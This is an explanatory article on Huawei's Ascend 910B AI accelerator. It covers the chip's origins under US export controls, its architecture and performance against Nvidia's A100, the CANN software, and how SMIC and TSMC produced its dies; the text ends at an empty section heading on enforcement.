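# Huawei's Ascend 910B AI Chip

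## What is the Ascend 910B, and why did Huawei build it?

The Ascend 910B is a chip for training and running artificial intelligence models in data centres. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, designed it through its chip subsidiary HiSilicon and has sold it in China since about 2023. It competes to replace the American company Nvidia's A100 chip, which US export controls have barred from sale to China since October 2022. The two chips have similar specifications, with the fastest version of the 910B listed at a higher peak speed.

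As of late 2026, the 910B is an old product. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, describes the Ascend 950 as Huawei's flagship for 2026 and the Ascend 910C as its most capable chip of 2025. Huawei made the 910C by combining two 910B processors in a single package, according to unnamed sources in a TechCentral report. Most of what follows about the 910B, especially who made it and in what numbers, is therefore also relevant to the 910C.

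### How an AI chip fits together

An AI accelerator is a processor that is less versatile than an ordinary one but faster at multiplying large grids of numbers. A neural network is, in practice, a set of such grids, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying such grids together. An ordinary processor does a modest number of multiplications at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small multiplying circuits working at once. Huawei's design groups these circuits into repeated blocks called AI cores. Each core contains a matrix unit (also known as a cube unit), which multiplies the grids, and one or two vector units, which handle the lighter operations between those multiplications.

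Engineers calculate the chip's peak speed by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. The usual unit is TFLOPS (FP16), or trillions of operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Real jobs run below peak speed because the circuits spend part of their time waiting for data.

That waiting is why memory matters. The silicon that does the arithmetic is a die, a rectangle cut from a round wafer. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are memory dies piled on top of one another, sit beside it. The die and stacks rest on an interposer, usually another piece of silicon, whose dense copper wiring carries data between them far faster than a circuit board could. Customers buy the whole assembly, which is called the package. Epoch AI points out that people use "chip" for both the die and the package. This makes production figures confusing.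 A million working dies would make at most a million 910Bs or half a million 910Cs, and each package would also need its own memory.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington calculated that a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for 120 dies of the size Huawei used in the first Ascend 910, about 456 square millimetres each. Defects spoil some of these dies, and the share that works to specification is called the yield. Larger dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. Chip designers therefore build in redundancy, so the maker can switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a slightly slower model. Models of the first Ascend 910 had between 30 and 32 active cores.

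### The first Ascend 910

Huawei announced planned specifications for the original Ascend 910 in 2018 and launched the chip in Shenzhen on 23 August 2019. Its launch release (Huawei, 2019) listed a speed of 256 TFLOPS and a maximum power draw of 310 watts, down from the planned 350. Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, called it the most powerful AI processor in the world, at a time when Nvidia had not yet released the A100. CSET later found five models of the Ascend 910 in technical documents. The fastest had a speed of 320 TFLOPS, compared with 312 for the A100.

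TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and analyses them, reported that the Huawei chip reached about 90% of the Nvidia A100's score on MLPerf, an industry speed test, when clusters of 512 chips trained an image-recognition network. Server makers still built it into their products, and CSET traced one server to government-affiliated computing centres in Changsha, Chongqing and Guizhou.

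TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in manufacturing chips to other firms' designs, made the chip for Huawei on a process known as N7+. This 7-nanometre-class process relies partly on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and Chinese factories cannot buy EUV machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, the package contained a compute die, a second die for input and output, four stacks of HBM and two dummy dies.

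### How the export controls created the 910B and its market

When Xu presented the chip, Huawei had already been under US sanctions for three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, and it keeps an Entity List of organisations that nobody may supply with controlled American goods or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Huawei on it with effect from 16 May 2019, along with 68 affiliates outside the United States, HiSilicon among them. BIS would presume against granting any licence. (CSET's account dates the listing to 2020, which is the year of the next rule.)

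TSMC could still make Huawei's chips after the listing, which applied only to items "subject to" US export regulations. Chips made in Taiwan mostly fell outside those regulations. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule” to Restrict Transfers* that a foreign-made item was exempt if it contained less than 25% controlled US content and fell outside a narrow rule on the direct products of US technology, even if the manufacturer used American equipment. Huawei was still clearly vulnerable. Fortune (2019), covering the launch of the Ascend 910, reported that the company was racing to fill gaps in its supply chain, and that its chip division could only design chips, depended on TSMC to make them, and used design software from two American suppliers.

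In May 2020 BIS closed the gap by widening the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that factories abroad make with US technology. According to WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again* (2020), a foreign factory now needed a licence for chips it made to Huawei or HiSilicon designs with certain US-controlled equipment, if it knew the chips were bound for Huawei or a listed affiliate. TSMC complied, although Huawei was its second-largest customer, as Caixin Global noted in *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May and pledged to ship it no wafers after 14 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Cut Off Supply to Huawei In September*.

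The sanctions prevented Huawei from replenishing its stockpile of TSMC chips for the first Ascend 910. TechInsights reported that Huawei could no longer supply systems containing the chip and could only rent out time on it through its own cloud service. The sanctions also blocked improvements to the design, including a move to a 5-nanometre process.

Huawei was left with a product that Chinese customers wanted and no one to manufacture it. The domestic candidate was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, which was working towards 7-nanometre-class production without EUV machines. A chip design is specific to the process it will run on, so Huawei could not simply hand SMIC the old files. CSET estimates that redesigning the chip and getting it made in China took at least two years. Die photographs bear out that the 910B is a different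 piece of silicon with fewer cores, and no relabelled 910. (SMIC turned out not to be the only source: in 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a 910B.)

The loss of TSMC is the most likely reason Huawei built the 910B. The chip became China's commercial answer to the A100 ban, and people often describe it that way, but the ban came too late to explain why Huawei designed it. The first documents to mention the chip are from October 2022, the same month Washington barred the A100, and a new AI chip normally takes years to develop. It is less certain how early the work began. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) cautions that Huawei may have designed the 910B, or even ordered it, before the sanctions hit.

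The October 2022 export controls restricted Huawei's future customers, as earlier controls had restricted Huawei. Chinese AI developers had built on Nvidia chips. By mid-2022 the hedge fund High-Flyer, parent of the AI company DeepSeek, owned more than 10,000 A100s, and four large Chinese technology companies had as many. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives the fullest account of what happened next. It was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that interviewed officials and industry sources. The rules issued on 7 October restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Officials knew this would block sales of the A100 and the coming H100, and they expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017.

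They had overlooked that Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses, which the company can blow after production to disable a faulty component. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links to just below the threshold, left their processing power unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800. It also sold a similarly limited version of the H100, which took some re-engineering, as the H800. Both were legal, and CSIS cites reporting that they were so close to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling. Few buyers, then, probably felt much pressure to move their software to an unfamiliar Huawei chip. For about a year, the ban probably did little for the 910B beyond showing buyers the risk of relying on Nvidia.

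BIS revised the thresholds in October 2023 to bar the A800, the H800 and any comparable chip from another supplier. Of all the steps since 2019, this one probably did the most to increase demand for the 910B. The research firm TrendForce had anticipated the effect in an analysis that TechPowerUp republished. It judged the 910B slightly slower than the A800 and harder to use efficiently, because Huawei's software differs so much from Nvidia's, but thought wider US restrictions might force Chinese companies to switch to it anyway.

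### When it appeared, and what Huawei says about it

Huawei never held a launch event for the 910B, so its release date is uncertain. The safest reading is that the chip appeared in technical documents in 2022 and reached the market in 2023. CSET found it in documents from October 2022 and, in an endnote, considered it unlikely that Huawei marketed it to outsiders before early 2023. In its main text, though, CSET says Huawei was selling the chip two years after the 2020 cut-off, and this earlier date has spread more widely. Bloomberg, citing CSET, wrote that the 910B was in server products as early as 2022, and *Surprise*, from the German technology news site heise online, mentions unofficial sales to Chinese cloud companies since that year. Neither identifies a particular sale. Chinese news outlets began to cover the chip in 2023, and in August of that year the speech-technology company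 iFlytek unveiled a server containing it.

In October 2024, after news of the TechInsights teardown, the company told Bloomberg, "Huawei has never launched the 910B chip." Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* had Huawei claiming that the 910B "does not exist", and heise online took the statement as a denial that the chip had ever come to market. Huawei's wording is narrower than either version, and it can be literally true of a chip that had no launch event and reaches customers inside cards and servers with other names on them.

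As a denial that Huawei makes and supplies the 910B, it would be very hard to believe. TechInsights bought a card with one on it, and CSET worked from technical documentation for the chip itself and found it on offer through Huawei's cloud. (The same documentation tells against heise online's remark that none officially exists.)

### Names that are easy to confuse

Only a space separates the names of two different Huawei chips, the Ascend 910 B and the Ascend 910B. The 910 B is an older chip made by TSMC. It belongs to the first generation, from 2019, which has five models: the Ascend 910 A, 910 A Pro, 910 A Premium, 910 B and 910 B Pro. The 910B is the second generation and has at least four models (the 910B1, 910B2, 910B3 and 910B4), which differ in speed and in some cases memory. CSET cites a server, the Zhaohan RA5900-A, whose documentation of March 2022 offers the 910 A, the 910 B or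 the 910 B Pro. Anyone who mistook that 910 B for the 910B would date the newer chip seven months too early and get its manufacturing process wrong.

Huawei sells its AI hardware under the Atlas brand, and technical papers often name only the Atlas product, not the chip. The two most important products for the 910B are the Atlas 300T A2, a plug-in accelerator card, and the Atlas 800T A2, a complete training server with eight of the chips. TechInsights bought a 300T A2 and ground it down to identify the die. The "A2" distinguishes these products from Huawei's next hardware generation, which is labeled "A3" and uses the 910C. For example, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD links up to 384 910Cs, according to the notes on Ascend hardware that the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood maintains.

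## How does its performance compare with the A100's?

On paper, the two chips are about equal. The 910B3, one of the slower models, has a peak speed of 313 TFLOPS (FP16) against the A100's 312, and their memory bandwidths are within 3% of each other. In practice, performance depends heavily on software. A 910B can keep up with an A100 when specialists have tuned the code for the 910B, but it loses much of its speed on untuned code. An executive on Huawei's side gave the most specific figure for training large language models, 80% of the A100's efficiency.

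### Inside the AI core

Each of the 910B's AI cores has one matrix unit, which multiplies two 16-by-16 grids of numbers in a single operation, and two vector units for lighter work such as rescaling. The first Ascend 910 had only one vector unit per core. CSET thinks Huawei added the second because one was too slow to keep the matrix unit busy.

The 910B's matrix and vector units run separate instruction streams and have separate local memories. In an Nvidia chip, the matrix circuits sit in the same block as the general-purpose ones, and both can work on data in a shared memory. On the 910B, results passing between the two kinds of unit have to go through global memory, meaning the HBM and the large cache in front of it. Huawei enlarged that cache from 32 MB in the first 910 to 192 MB in the 910B, which keeps more of this traffic on the chip.

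The four models compare with the A100 as follows:

| Model | Active AI cores | Clock (GHz) | Peak TFLOPS (FP16) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B1 | 25, later 24 | about 1.84 | 400 (25 cores) | 64 GB | 1,600 GB/s |
| 910B2 | 24 | 1.8 | 376 | 64 GB | 1,600 GB/s |
| 910B3 | 20 | 1.8 | 313 | 64 GB | 1,600 GB/s |
| 910B4 | 20 | 1.65 | 280 | 32 GB | 800 GB/s |
| Nvidia A100 (40 GB) | 108 (a different kind of core) | – | 312 | 40 GB | 1,555 GB/s |

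Most of the Huawei figures come from technical documents that CSET collected, but two are inferences. The B1's clock speed is the speed at which 25 cores would produce 400 TFLOPS. The B2's core count is based on a second source. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 910B with 24 cores and 376 TFLOPS, which matches the output of 24 cores at the B2's clock speed. Nvidia also makes an 80 GB version of the A100 with faster memory, so the 910B's small lead in bandwidth holds only against the 40 GB version.

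### Where the peak figures come from

Multiplying two 16-by-16 grids takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications, each with an addition, or 8,192 operations. The matrix unit does this once per clock cycle. CSET's formula uses 8,704 operations per core per cycle, and the two vector units account for the other 512:

Peak TFLOPS = 8,704 × active cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

For the 910B3, with 20 cores at 1.8 GHz, the formula gives 313 TFLOPS. CSET also used the formula to catch errors in Huawei's documents. One listed the 910B3 at 1.65 GHz. That would have made every term in the formula the same as for the 910B4, even though the 910B3 is 33 TFLOPS faster, so CSET concluded that the true clock speed was 1.8 GHz. For the 910B4, some documents list 1.5 GHz and others 1.65 GHz. Using 1.65 GHz gives a result closer to the advertised 280 TFLOPS.

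*Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts only the matrix unit's 8,192 operations, which lowers the 910B3's peak to 295 TFLOPS. This figure is fairer to compare with the A100's 312 TFLOPS, because Nvidia's figure also covers only matrix circuits. By this measure, the 910B3 is about 5% slower than the A100, but the 24-core and 25-core models are still faster.

The change in how Huawei counts peak performance also overstates the 910B's improvement over the first-generation 910. The fastest 910B has a peak of 400 TFLOPS, compared with 320 for the fastest 910. CSET attributes half of the 80 TFLOPS gain to a higher clock speed, a quarter to the additional vector unit and a quarter to the change in counting. Huawei had left the vector units out of the first 910's peak, probably because machine-learning software could not use them directly. CSET estimates that the first 910's peak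 would have been 340 TFLOPS under the new method, so the real improvement was 60 TFLOPS.

This split does not fit CSET's own formula very well. In the formula, the vector units supply 512 of the 8,704 operations, or about 6%. That is roughly 24 of the 910B's 400 TFLOPS, but CSET's split gives them 40. Comparing only the matrix units avoids this problem. Their peak rose 18%, from 320 to about 376 TFLOPS. This gain of about 56 TFLOPS is close to CSET's figure of 60, so CSET's main conclusion still holds.

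Clock speed contributed more to the gain than the split suggests. It rose by about half, from roughly 1.2 GHz if all 32 of the original 910's cores were active, but part of that increase only offset the 910B's smaller number of cores. The 910B has at most 25, which CSET suspects is due to low yields or scarce capacity at SMIC. Memory improved more than arithmetic performance, with bandwidth rising by 30% and maximum capacity doubling.

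### Measured speed

The 910B comes close to its peak speed on the work it was designed for, multiplying large, dense matrices. Xue and colleagues, at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, measured 259 TFLOPS in FP16, or 88% of the matrix units' peak. The 910B and its successor, the 910C, reached only about 0.7 to 1.5 TFLOPS when multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers, because each number fetched from memory is used in very few calculations. Any chip, including Nvidia's, slows down on such work.

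Two Chinese teams have published direct comparisons with an A100, both on sparse matrix multiplication. A sparse matrix consists mostly of zeros, which a program can skip to save time. Such matrices appear in scientific computing, in neural networks that process graphs and in models from which developers have removed unimportant weights. Sparse multiplication is a hard test for the 910B because its matrix unit processes full 16-by-16 grids, which makes skipping zeros awkward.

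In *AscSpMM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own program for multiplying sparse matrices, run on a 910B3, with several existing programs run on a 40 GB A100. They used 48 artificial test cases, with matrices of up to 16,384 rows in which 90% to 99.9% of the entries were zero. On average, the 910B3 was 5.8 times as fast as the A100 running cuSPARSE, Nvidia's standard library for the task. However, cuSPARSE was a weak baseline, because in 40 of the 48 cases the A100 would have been at least as fast multiplying the full matrices, zeros included.

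Against two specialised A100 programs, the 910B3's average speedup fell to 1.39 times over Sputnik and 1.16 times over Magicube, and it was slower in some cases. The non-zero entries in the artificial matrices were arranged in columns of 16, the height used by Li and colleagues' storage format, which could have favoured the Huawei chip. But the 910B3 was also faster on average on 14 matrices from real applications, by 1.37 and 1.30 times respectively.

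Wang, Shao and colleagues (2027) reached a similar result in *Ascend-SpMM* with a larger set of 820 real matrices. They name only the server, an Atlas 800I A2, but the chip's specifications (20 matrix units, 40 vector units, 32 GB of memory and a peak of 280 TFLOPS) match the 910B4's. One of the six authors works for Huawei. Depending on the precision and the size of the dense matrix, their program on the Huawei chip averaged 2.5 to 4.5 times the speed of cuSPARSE on a 40 GB A100. FlashSparse, the best A100 program they tried, averaged 2.9 to 4.8 times, also relative to cuSPARSE. The 910B4 beat FlashSparse in one of four configurations, even though it has about half the A100's memory bandwidth.

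These tests show that the 910B can compete with the A100 on an irregular task, but they are weak evidence of how it performs when training a language model, which consists mostly of dense matrix multiplication. Li and colleagues' program never exceeded 17.6 TFLOPS of useful work, less than 6% of the chip's peak, so the tests mostly measured how well each program moved data.

Wang and colleagues also compared their program with older Ascend software. For each matrix, they used the fastest earlier method they had tested on the same chip, and their program was 13 to 21 times as fast on average. A buyer using the older code would have concluded that the 910B was unsuitable for this task.

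### Why moving data costs time

Much of that difference comes from the separation of the matrix and vector units. In Li and colleagues' program, the vector units read the positions of the non-zero entries, gather the matching rows of the other matrix and pack them into a regular block. They write the block to global memory, and the matrix unit then reads it and does the multiplication. Wang and colleagues put the delay for fetching data from global memory at more than 100 nanoseconds, compared with about 5 for an operation in the matrix unit. If each unit waits for the other to finish, both are idle most of the time.

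The remedy is to overlap the steps. Li and colleagues set aside two slots in global memory so that the vector units could fill one while the matrix unit worked from the other. This made their program 1.63 times as fast as a version without the overlap. Nvidia's hardware does more of this coordination itself, whereas on an Ascend chip the programmer has to schedule the transfers and tell each unit when to wait.

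Language models run into the same obstacle in attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier words of a text against each other. Attention alternates between matrix multiplications and vector work. *AMLA* (Liao, Hu et al., 2025), a paper by Huawei employees, describes the problem on the 910C, whose two dies have the same split design. In one common form of attention, the running result is 256 KB. Each vector unit has only 192 KB of local memory, which it also needs for other data, so even half of the result is difficult to keep there. The chip therefore moves the result to the vector units and back at every step.

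Liao and colleagues developed a new algorithm that replaces the multiplication in that step with an addition that the chip can carry out directly in global memory. Together with better overlapping, it brought their program to 86.8% of the 910C's peak without any change to the hardware.

### What Huawei and its partners say

Huawei's partners have described the chip as the A100's equal since 2023. In August of that year, iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said Huawei's AI chip could match the A100. iFlytek had a stake in the claim because it was launching a server built around the chip. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2024) reported that some people in the industry also considered the two chips on a par in computing power. That is a fair description of their peak figures, but not necessarily of the performance customers can get.

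According to Williams, in *Huawei claims its AI chip is faster than Nvidia A100*, Wang Tao, chief operating officer of Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng ecosystem, said at a 2024 conference in Nanjing that the 910B delivers 80% of the A100's efficiency in training large language models but beats it by 20% in some other tests. Nobody can check these numbers without knowing the names of the tests or the model of 910B, but they are plausible. The 24-core model's peak is 20% above the A100's, so a test that mostly multiplies large matrices could show a lead of that size. Training also involves vector work and constant communication between chips, so a 20% shortfall there would not be surprising. The training figure is also more believable because Wang was conceding an advantage to Nvidia.

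### Large training runs

Huawei has trained very large language models on Ascend chips, which is better evidence of the chips' performance than a claim at a conference. The usual measure of a training run's efficiency is model FLOPS utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' combined peak speed that goes to useful computation.

*Pangu Ultra* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes how Huawei's team trained a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text, on 8,192 chips. The model had 135 billion parameters and learned from 13.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The team reached an MFU of about 43% by dividing the work carefully among the chips. It then raised the MFU to more than 52% by merging separate steps so that chips could calculate and communicate at the same time.

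The paper calls the hardware only "Ascend NPUs". They are probably 910Bs, because each had 64 GB of memory and each server held eight, which matches the 910B's standard training server. They could also be 910Cs, since a 910C has 64 GB for each of its two dies and some 910C servers hold eight dies.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), also by the Pangu Team, identifies the chip more clearly, naming the "Ascend 910B platform" when explaining how the team chose the model's design. The model has 718 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many small sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but chips must constantly exchange tokens, and some receive more work than others. The first version of the training system reached an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. After the team reorganised the communication and balanced the load, it reached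 30.0% on about 6,000. Throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second, an increase of roughly 60% per chip.

Huawei's engineers also designed the model for the chip. They simulated about 10,000 possible designs and favoured wide layers, because the chip has a lot of computing power relative to its memory and network bandwidth. They chose sizes divisible by 256 so that the matrices would split evenly into 16-by-16 grids. A customer bringing a model designed for Nvidia chips would have found it harder to reach 30%.

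Huawei ran both sets of tests on its own chips and did not train the same models on A100s for comparison. An MFU of 52% shows that thousands of Ascend chips can work together efficiently, but without A100 results it cannot confirm or refute Wang Tao's 80% figure.

### CANN and its difficulties

Programmers use Ascend chips through a software layer called CANN, which includes a compiler, libraries of ready-made operations and tools for communication between chips. Nvidia's counterpart is CUDA, which had about two million registered developers when the South China Morning Post compared the two. A company that leaves CUDA has to solve many problems that Nvidia and its customers have already solved. CSIS estimated that moving all of DeepSeek's work to CANN would take several years. It noted that Google needed two to three years to get much benefit from a comparable change, even with its own chips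 and heavy investment.

Early users of CANN complained about instability as well as missing features. According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that even Huawei's own employees found it "difficult and unstable to use" and that it crashed often. DeepSeek later evaluated CANN, and industry sources told CSIS that its verdict was very negative and that it expected Ascend chips and their software to need years to become a viable alternative. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but DeepSeek's judgement carries weight because its engineers had written code for Nvidia chips at a level below CUDA, so they were better equipped than most to cope with difficult tools.

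By 2026 the software had improved but was still uneven. Zhou and colleagues, from Nanjing University and Huawei, tested version 9.0 of CANN on a 24-core 910B, using about 80,000 matrix shapes typical of recommendation systems, many of them very long and thin. Huawei's standard library averaged 71.5 TFLOPS on these shapes, against a peak of 376. Much of that gap is unavoidable on any chip, because thin matrices involve too little arithmetic for the amount of data fetched. But the team's own program averaged 91.0 TFLOPS on the same shapes and was faster than the library on 91% of them.

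In one example, a matrix multiplication with only three rows but 87,087 entries to sum for each result, Huawei's library used only one of the 24 cores. The new program divided the long sums among all 24 and finished 22 times as fast. Gains in complete recommendation models were smaller, between 9% and 48%, because matrix multiplication is only part of the work.

Other gaps remained late in the year. Wang and colleagues, using version 8.5, found that two popular toolkits for graph neural networks had no built-in sparse multiplication on Ascend chips. The toolkits used a slower method instead, which ran out of memory on larger graphs. Zhou and colleagues excluded Triton, a tool for writing fast chip code without managing every detail, from their comparison because its Ascend code ran far slower than Huawei's own library.

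## Who made the dies, SMIC or TSMC?

Both SMIC and TSMC made dies for the 910B. SMIC is the chip's domestic manufacturer, but TSMC also made between two and three million of the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and those dies reached Huawei despite US export controls. Huawei has not disclosed how many 910Bs use SMIC dies and how many use TSMC dies. TSMC's dies probably mattered more in 2024, when SMIC was still struggling to produce working dies in quantity.

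### How SMIC makes a 7-nanometre chip

SMIC has two 7-nanometre-class processes, N+1 and its denser successor, N+2, and N+2 is the better supported of the two for the 910B. CSET and CSIS both link the chip to N+2. Tom's Hardware named N+1 in its article on the die photographs, but another of its articles, *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, refers to the second-generation process, which SMIC also uses for the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone processor.

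SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is too long to draw the finest patterns in one exposure. It splits layers with such patterns into several exposures, with etching and other steps in between. Each extra step adds cost and another chance of a defect.

TSMC made Nvidia's A100 on a 7-nanometre process that also did not use EUV, so older lithography cannot be SMIC's whole problem. CSIS attributes the problem to a shortage of American tools for etching, depositing thin films, inspection and measurement. Without enough inspection tools, engineers find faults late and have trouble tracing them to a particular step. Low output also slows improvement, because engineers refine a process mainly by running it. According to Tom's Hardware, the Korean business daily Chosun.biz also reported that SMIC lacked spare parts and maintenance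 engineers, and that foreign suppliers were reluctant to service its machines.

SMIC's only active 7-nanometre line is at its SN2 plant in Shanghai. In March 2025, CSIS put output at about 20,000 wafers a month and expected it to grow rapidly. Its sources said that two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had legally bought American tools after assuring the suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometres. The two companies hardly used some of these tools, which had moved to SN2 by early 2025, along with others from a Huawei factory in Dongguan. SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025.

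*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a more conservative estimate of 45,000 for the same date, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. These totals cover all of SMIC's customers. Ascend dies took up a fairly small share because phone processors yield better and make more business sense.

### Why the 910B has fewer cores than its predecessor

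Before anyone had published photographs of the die, CSET suggested two possible explanations for why the 910B had only 20 to 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 in the first Ascend 910. The die might still have 32 cores, with many switched off because of defects. Or Huawei might have designed a smaller die with fewer cores, to get more dies from each of SMIC's scarce wafers.

In CSET's example, removing six of the first 910's cores, at 5.7 square millimetres each, would shrink the die from 456 to 422 square millimetres and raise the number of dies per wafer from 120 to 131, a gain of 9%. CSET warned that the real calculation was more complicated, since Huawei had also added vector units and a much larger cache.

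The photographs show that neither explanation is quite right. Tom's Hardware reported that the die measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or 665.61 square millimetres, and appears to have 25 cores. Huawei did remove cores, but the die is 46% larger than its predecessor, so far fewer fit on a wafer. Tom's Hardware thought the most likely reason for the larger die was that SMIC packs transistors less densely than TSMC. The larger cache must also account for some of the growth.

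Switched-off cores still explain why the slower models have only 20, so Huawei can sell a die with as many as five faulty cores.

### What a 20% yield means

CSIS calculated that about 80 dies of 665.61 square millimetres fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. A source told CSIS that roughly 20% of the dies were fully functional, which gives 16 good dies per wafer. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC could have made at most 320,000 good dies a month, and only if the line made nothing else.

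The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land at random and that any one of them ruins a die:

Yield = e^(−area × defect density)

For a die of 6.66 square centimetres, a 20% yield implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and a 40% yield about 0.14. SMIC would have to eliminate a little over two-fifths of its defects to double its yield from 20% to 40%.

Smaller chips have much higher yields on the same line. The Kirin 9000S phone chip measures about 107 square millimetres, according to a reader's comment under the Tom's Hardware article on yields. That is less than a sixth of the 910B's area. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, 77% of these chips would work. CSIS heard that the actual figure was between 50% and 70%.

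The mismatch shows the model's limits. A 70% yield on the phone chip would imply 0.33 defects per square centimetre, and at that density only 11% of 910B dies would be flawless. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more of the large dies flawless than the formula predicts. The CSIS figure also includes dies whose defects do not affect performance.

TSMC's yield is a useful benchmark. When Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, about 41.5% of the dies were free of defects, according to CSIS. For the A100's 826-square-millimetre die, that implies about 0.11 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, about 49% of the 910B's smaller dies would have been free of defects.

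### The dispute over SMIC's yield

Published figures for SMIC's yield on Ascend chips range from 20% to 50%, and all come from anonymous sources. The figures differ partly because they refer to different chips. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) summarised the Reuters figures, and DIGITIMES summarised those from the Financial Times.

| Date | Origin | Yield | Chip |
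|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Chosun.biz | 20% | 910B |
| November 2024 | Reuters | 50% | 910B |
| November 2024 | Reuters | 20% | 910C |
| February 2025 | Financial Times | nearly 40% | 910C |
| March 2025 | CSIS | 20% | 910B |

The 50% figure is hard to believe if it includes only fully working dies. It would mean that SMIC, with worse tools, had matched the defect density TSMC achieved for Nvidia in 2020. The figure is much more plausible if it also includes dies with some cores switched off.

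Reuters' figures for the two chips are also oddly different, since the 910C uses two dies of the 910B type. The 910C figure may have been for finished packages. If each die had a 50% chance of working, both would work in 25% of pairs. CSIS's sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would bring the yield down to 19%. But chipmakers normally test dies before packaging them, so the close match to Reuters' figure may be a coincidence.

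The Financial Times reported that the higher yield had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. CSIS rejected the 40% figure. Its industry sources insisted that the yield was still 20%, and it suggested that the newspaper's sources had mistakenly counted dies that worked with degraded performance. Tom's Hardware had found a similar ambiguity in the Chosun.biz report, whose Korean wording could mean either that four in five processors were unusable or that four in five had some defect. Tom's Hardware thought a total yield of 20% would make production financially unreasonable.

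The CSIS explanation is persuasive, and Huawei's product range supports it. CSIS heard that customers had little interest in degraded dies, yet two of the four 910B models use only 20 of the 25 cores. Most likely, about a fifth of SMIC's dies were fully functional in early 2025 and Huawei could sell a larger share as slower models.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC maintains that it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, but a foundry's customer may be ordering for someone else. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) quotes a letter in which the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that Huawei had used Sophgo as a front company to obtain millions of Ascend dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024.

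TSMC had reason to be cautious even if Sophgo was buying the chips for itself. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report, said that US rules forbid TSMC to make certain advanced chips for customers in China without a licence. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this design for a company headquartered in China, because the design was clearly for AI and the chips might be diverted to Huawei.

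The supply came to light in October 2024, when Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made die in a 910B. TechInsights had told TSMC before publishing its findings, which prompted TSMC to notify the US Commerce Department, according to a source cited in The Japan Times (2024). Li, in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, instead attributes the notification to a suspicious order for a chip resembling the 910B. If that is right, TSMC's own checks deserve some of the credit. In its next annual report, TSMC said it had alerted the US and Taiwanese governments that October to a possible diversion (Taipei Times, 2025).

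TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of 7 nanometres or finer that could be used for AI. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List.

The dies also went into the 910C. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first analyses of that chip. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites TechInsights' finding that TSMC had made critical components.

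Three estimates of the number of dies are fairly close:

- **More than 2 million.** Government officials gave CSIS this figure for 910B dies that TSMC had made and Huawei now held.
- **Nearly 3 million.** Heim's figure, from April 2025, covers chips TSMC made that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei.
- **More than 2.9 million.** Patel and colleagues gave this figure in September 2025 for dies Huawei had received.

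The CSIS figure is a minimum, so it does not contradict the others. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 181,000 wafers to produce 2.9 million dies, which is nine months of its entire 7-nanometre output at 20,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues called the 2.9 million dies Huawei's "die bank" and wrote that Ascend production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without it. They expected it to run out by about mid-2026.

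### Enforcement since the teardown

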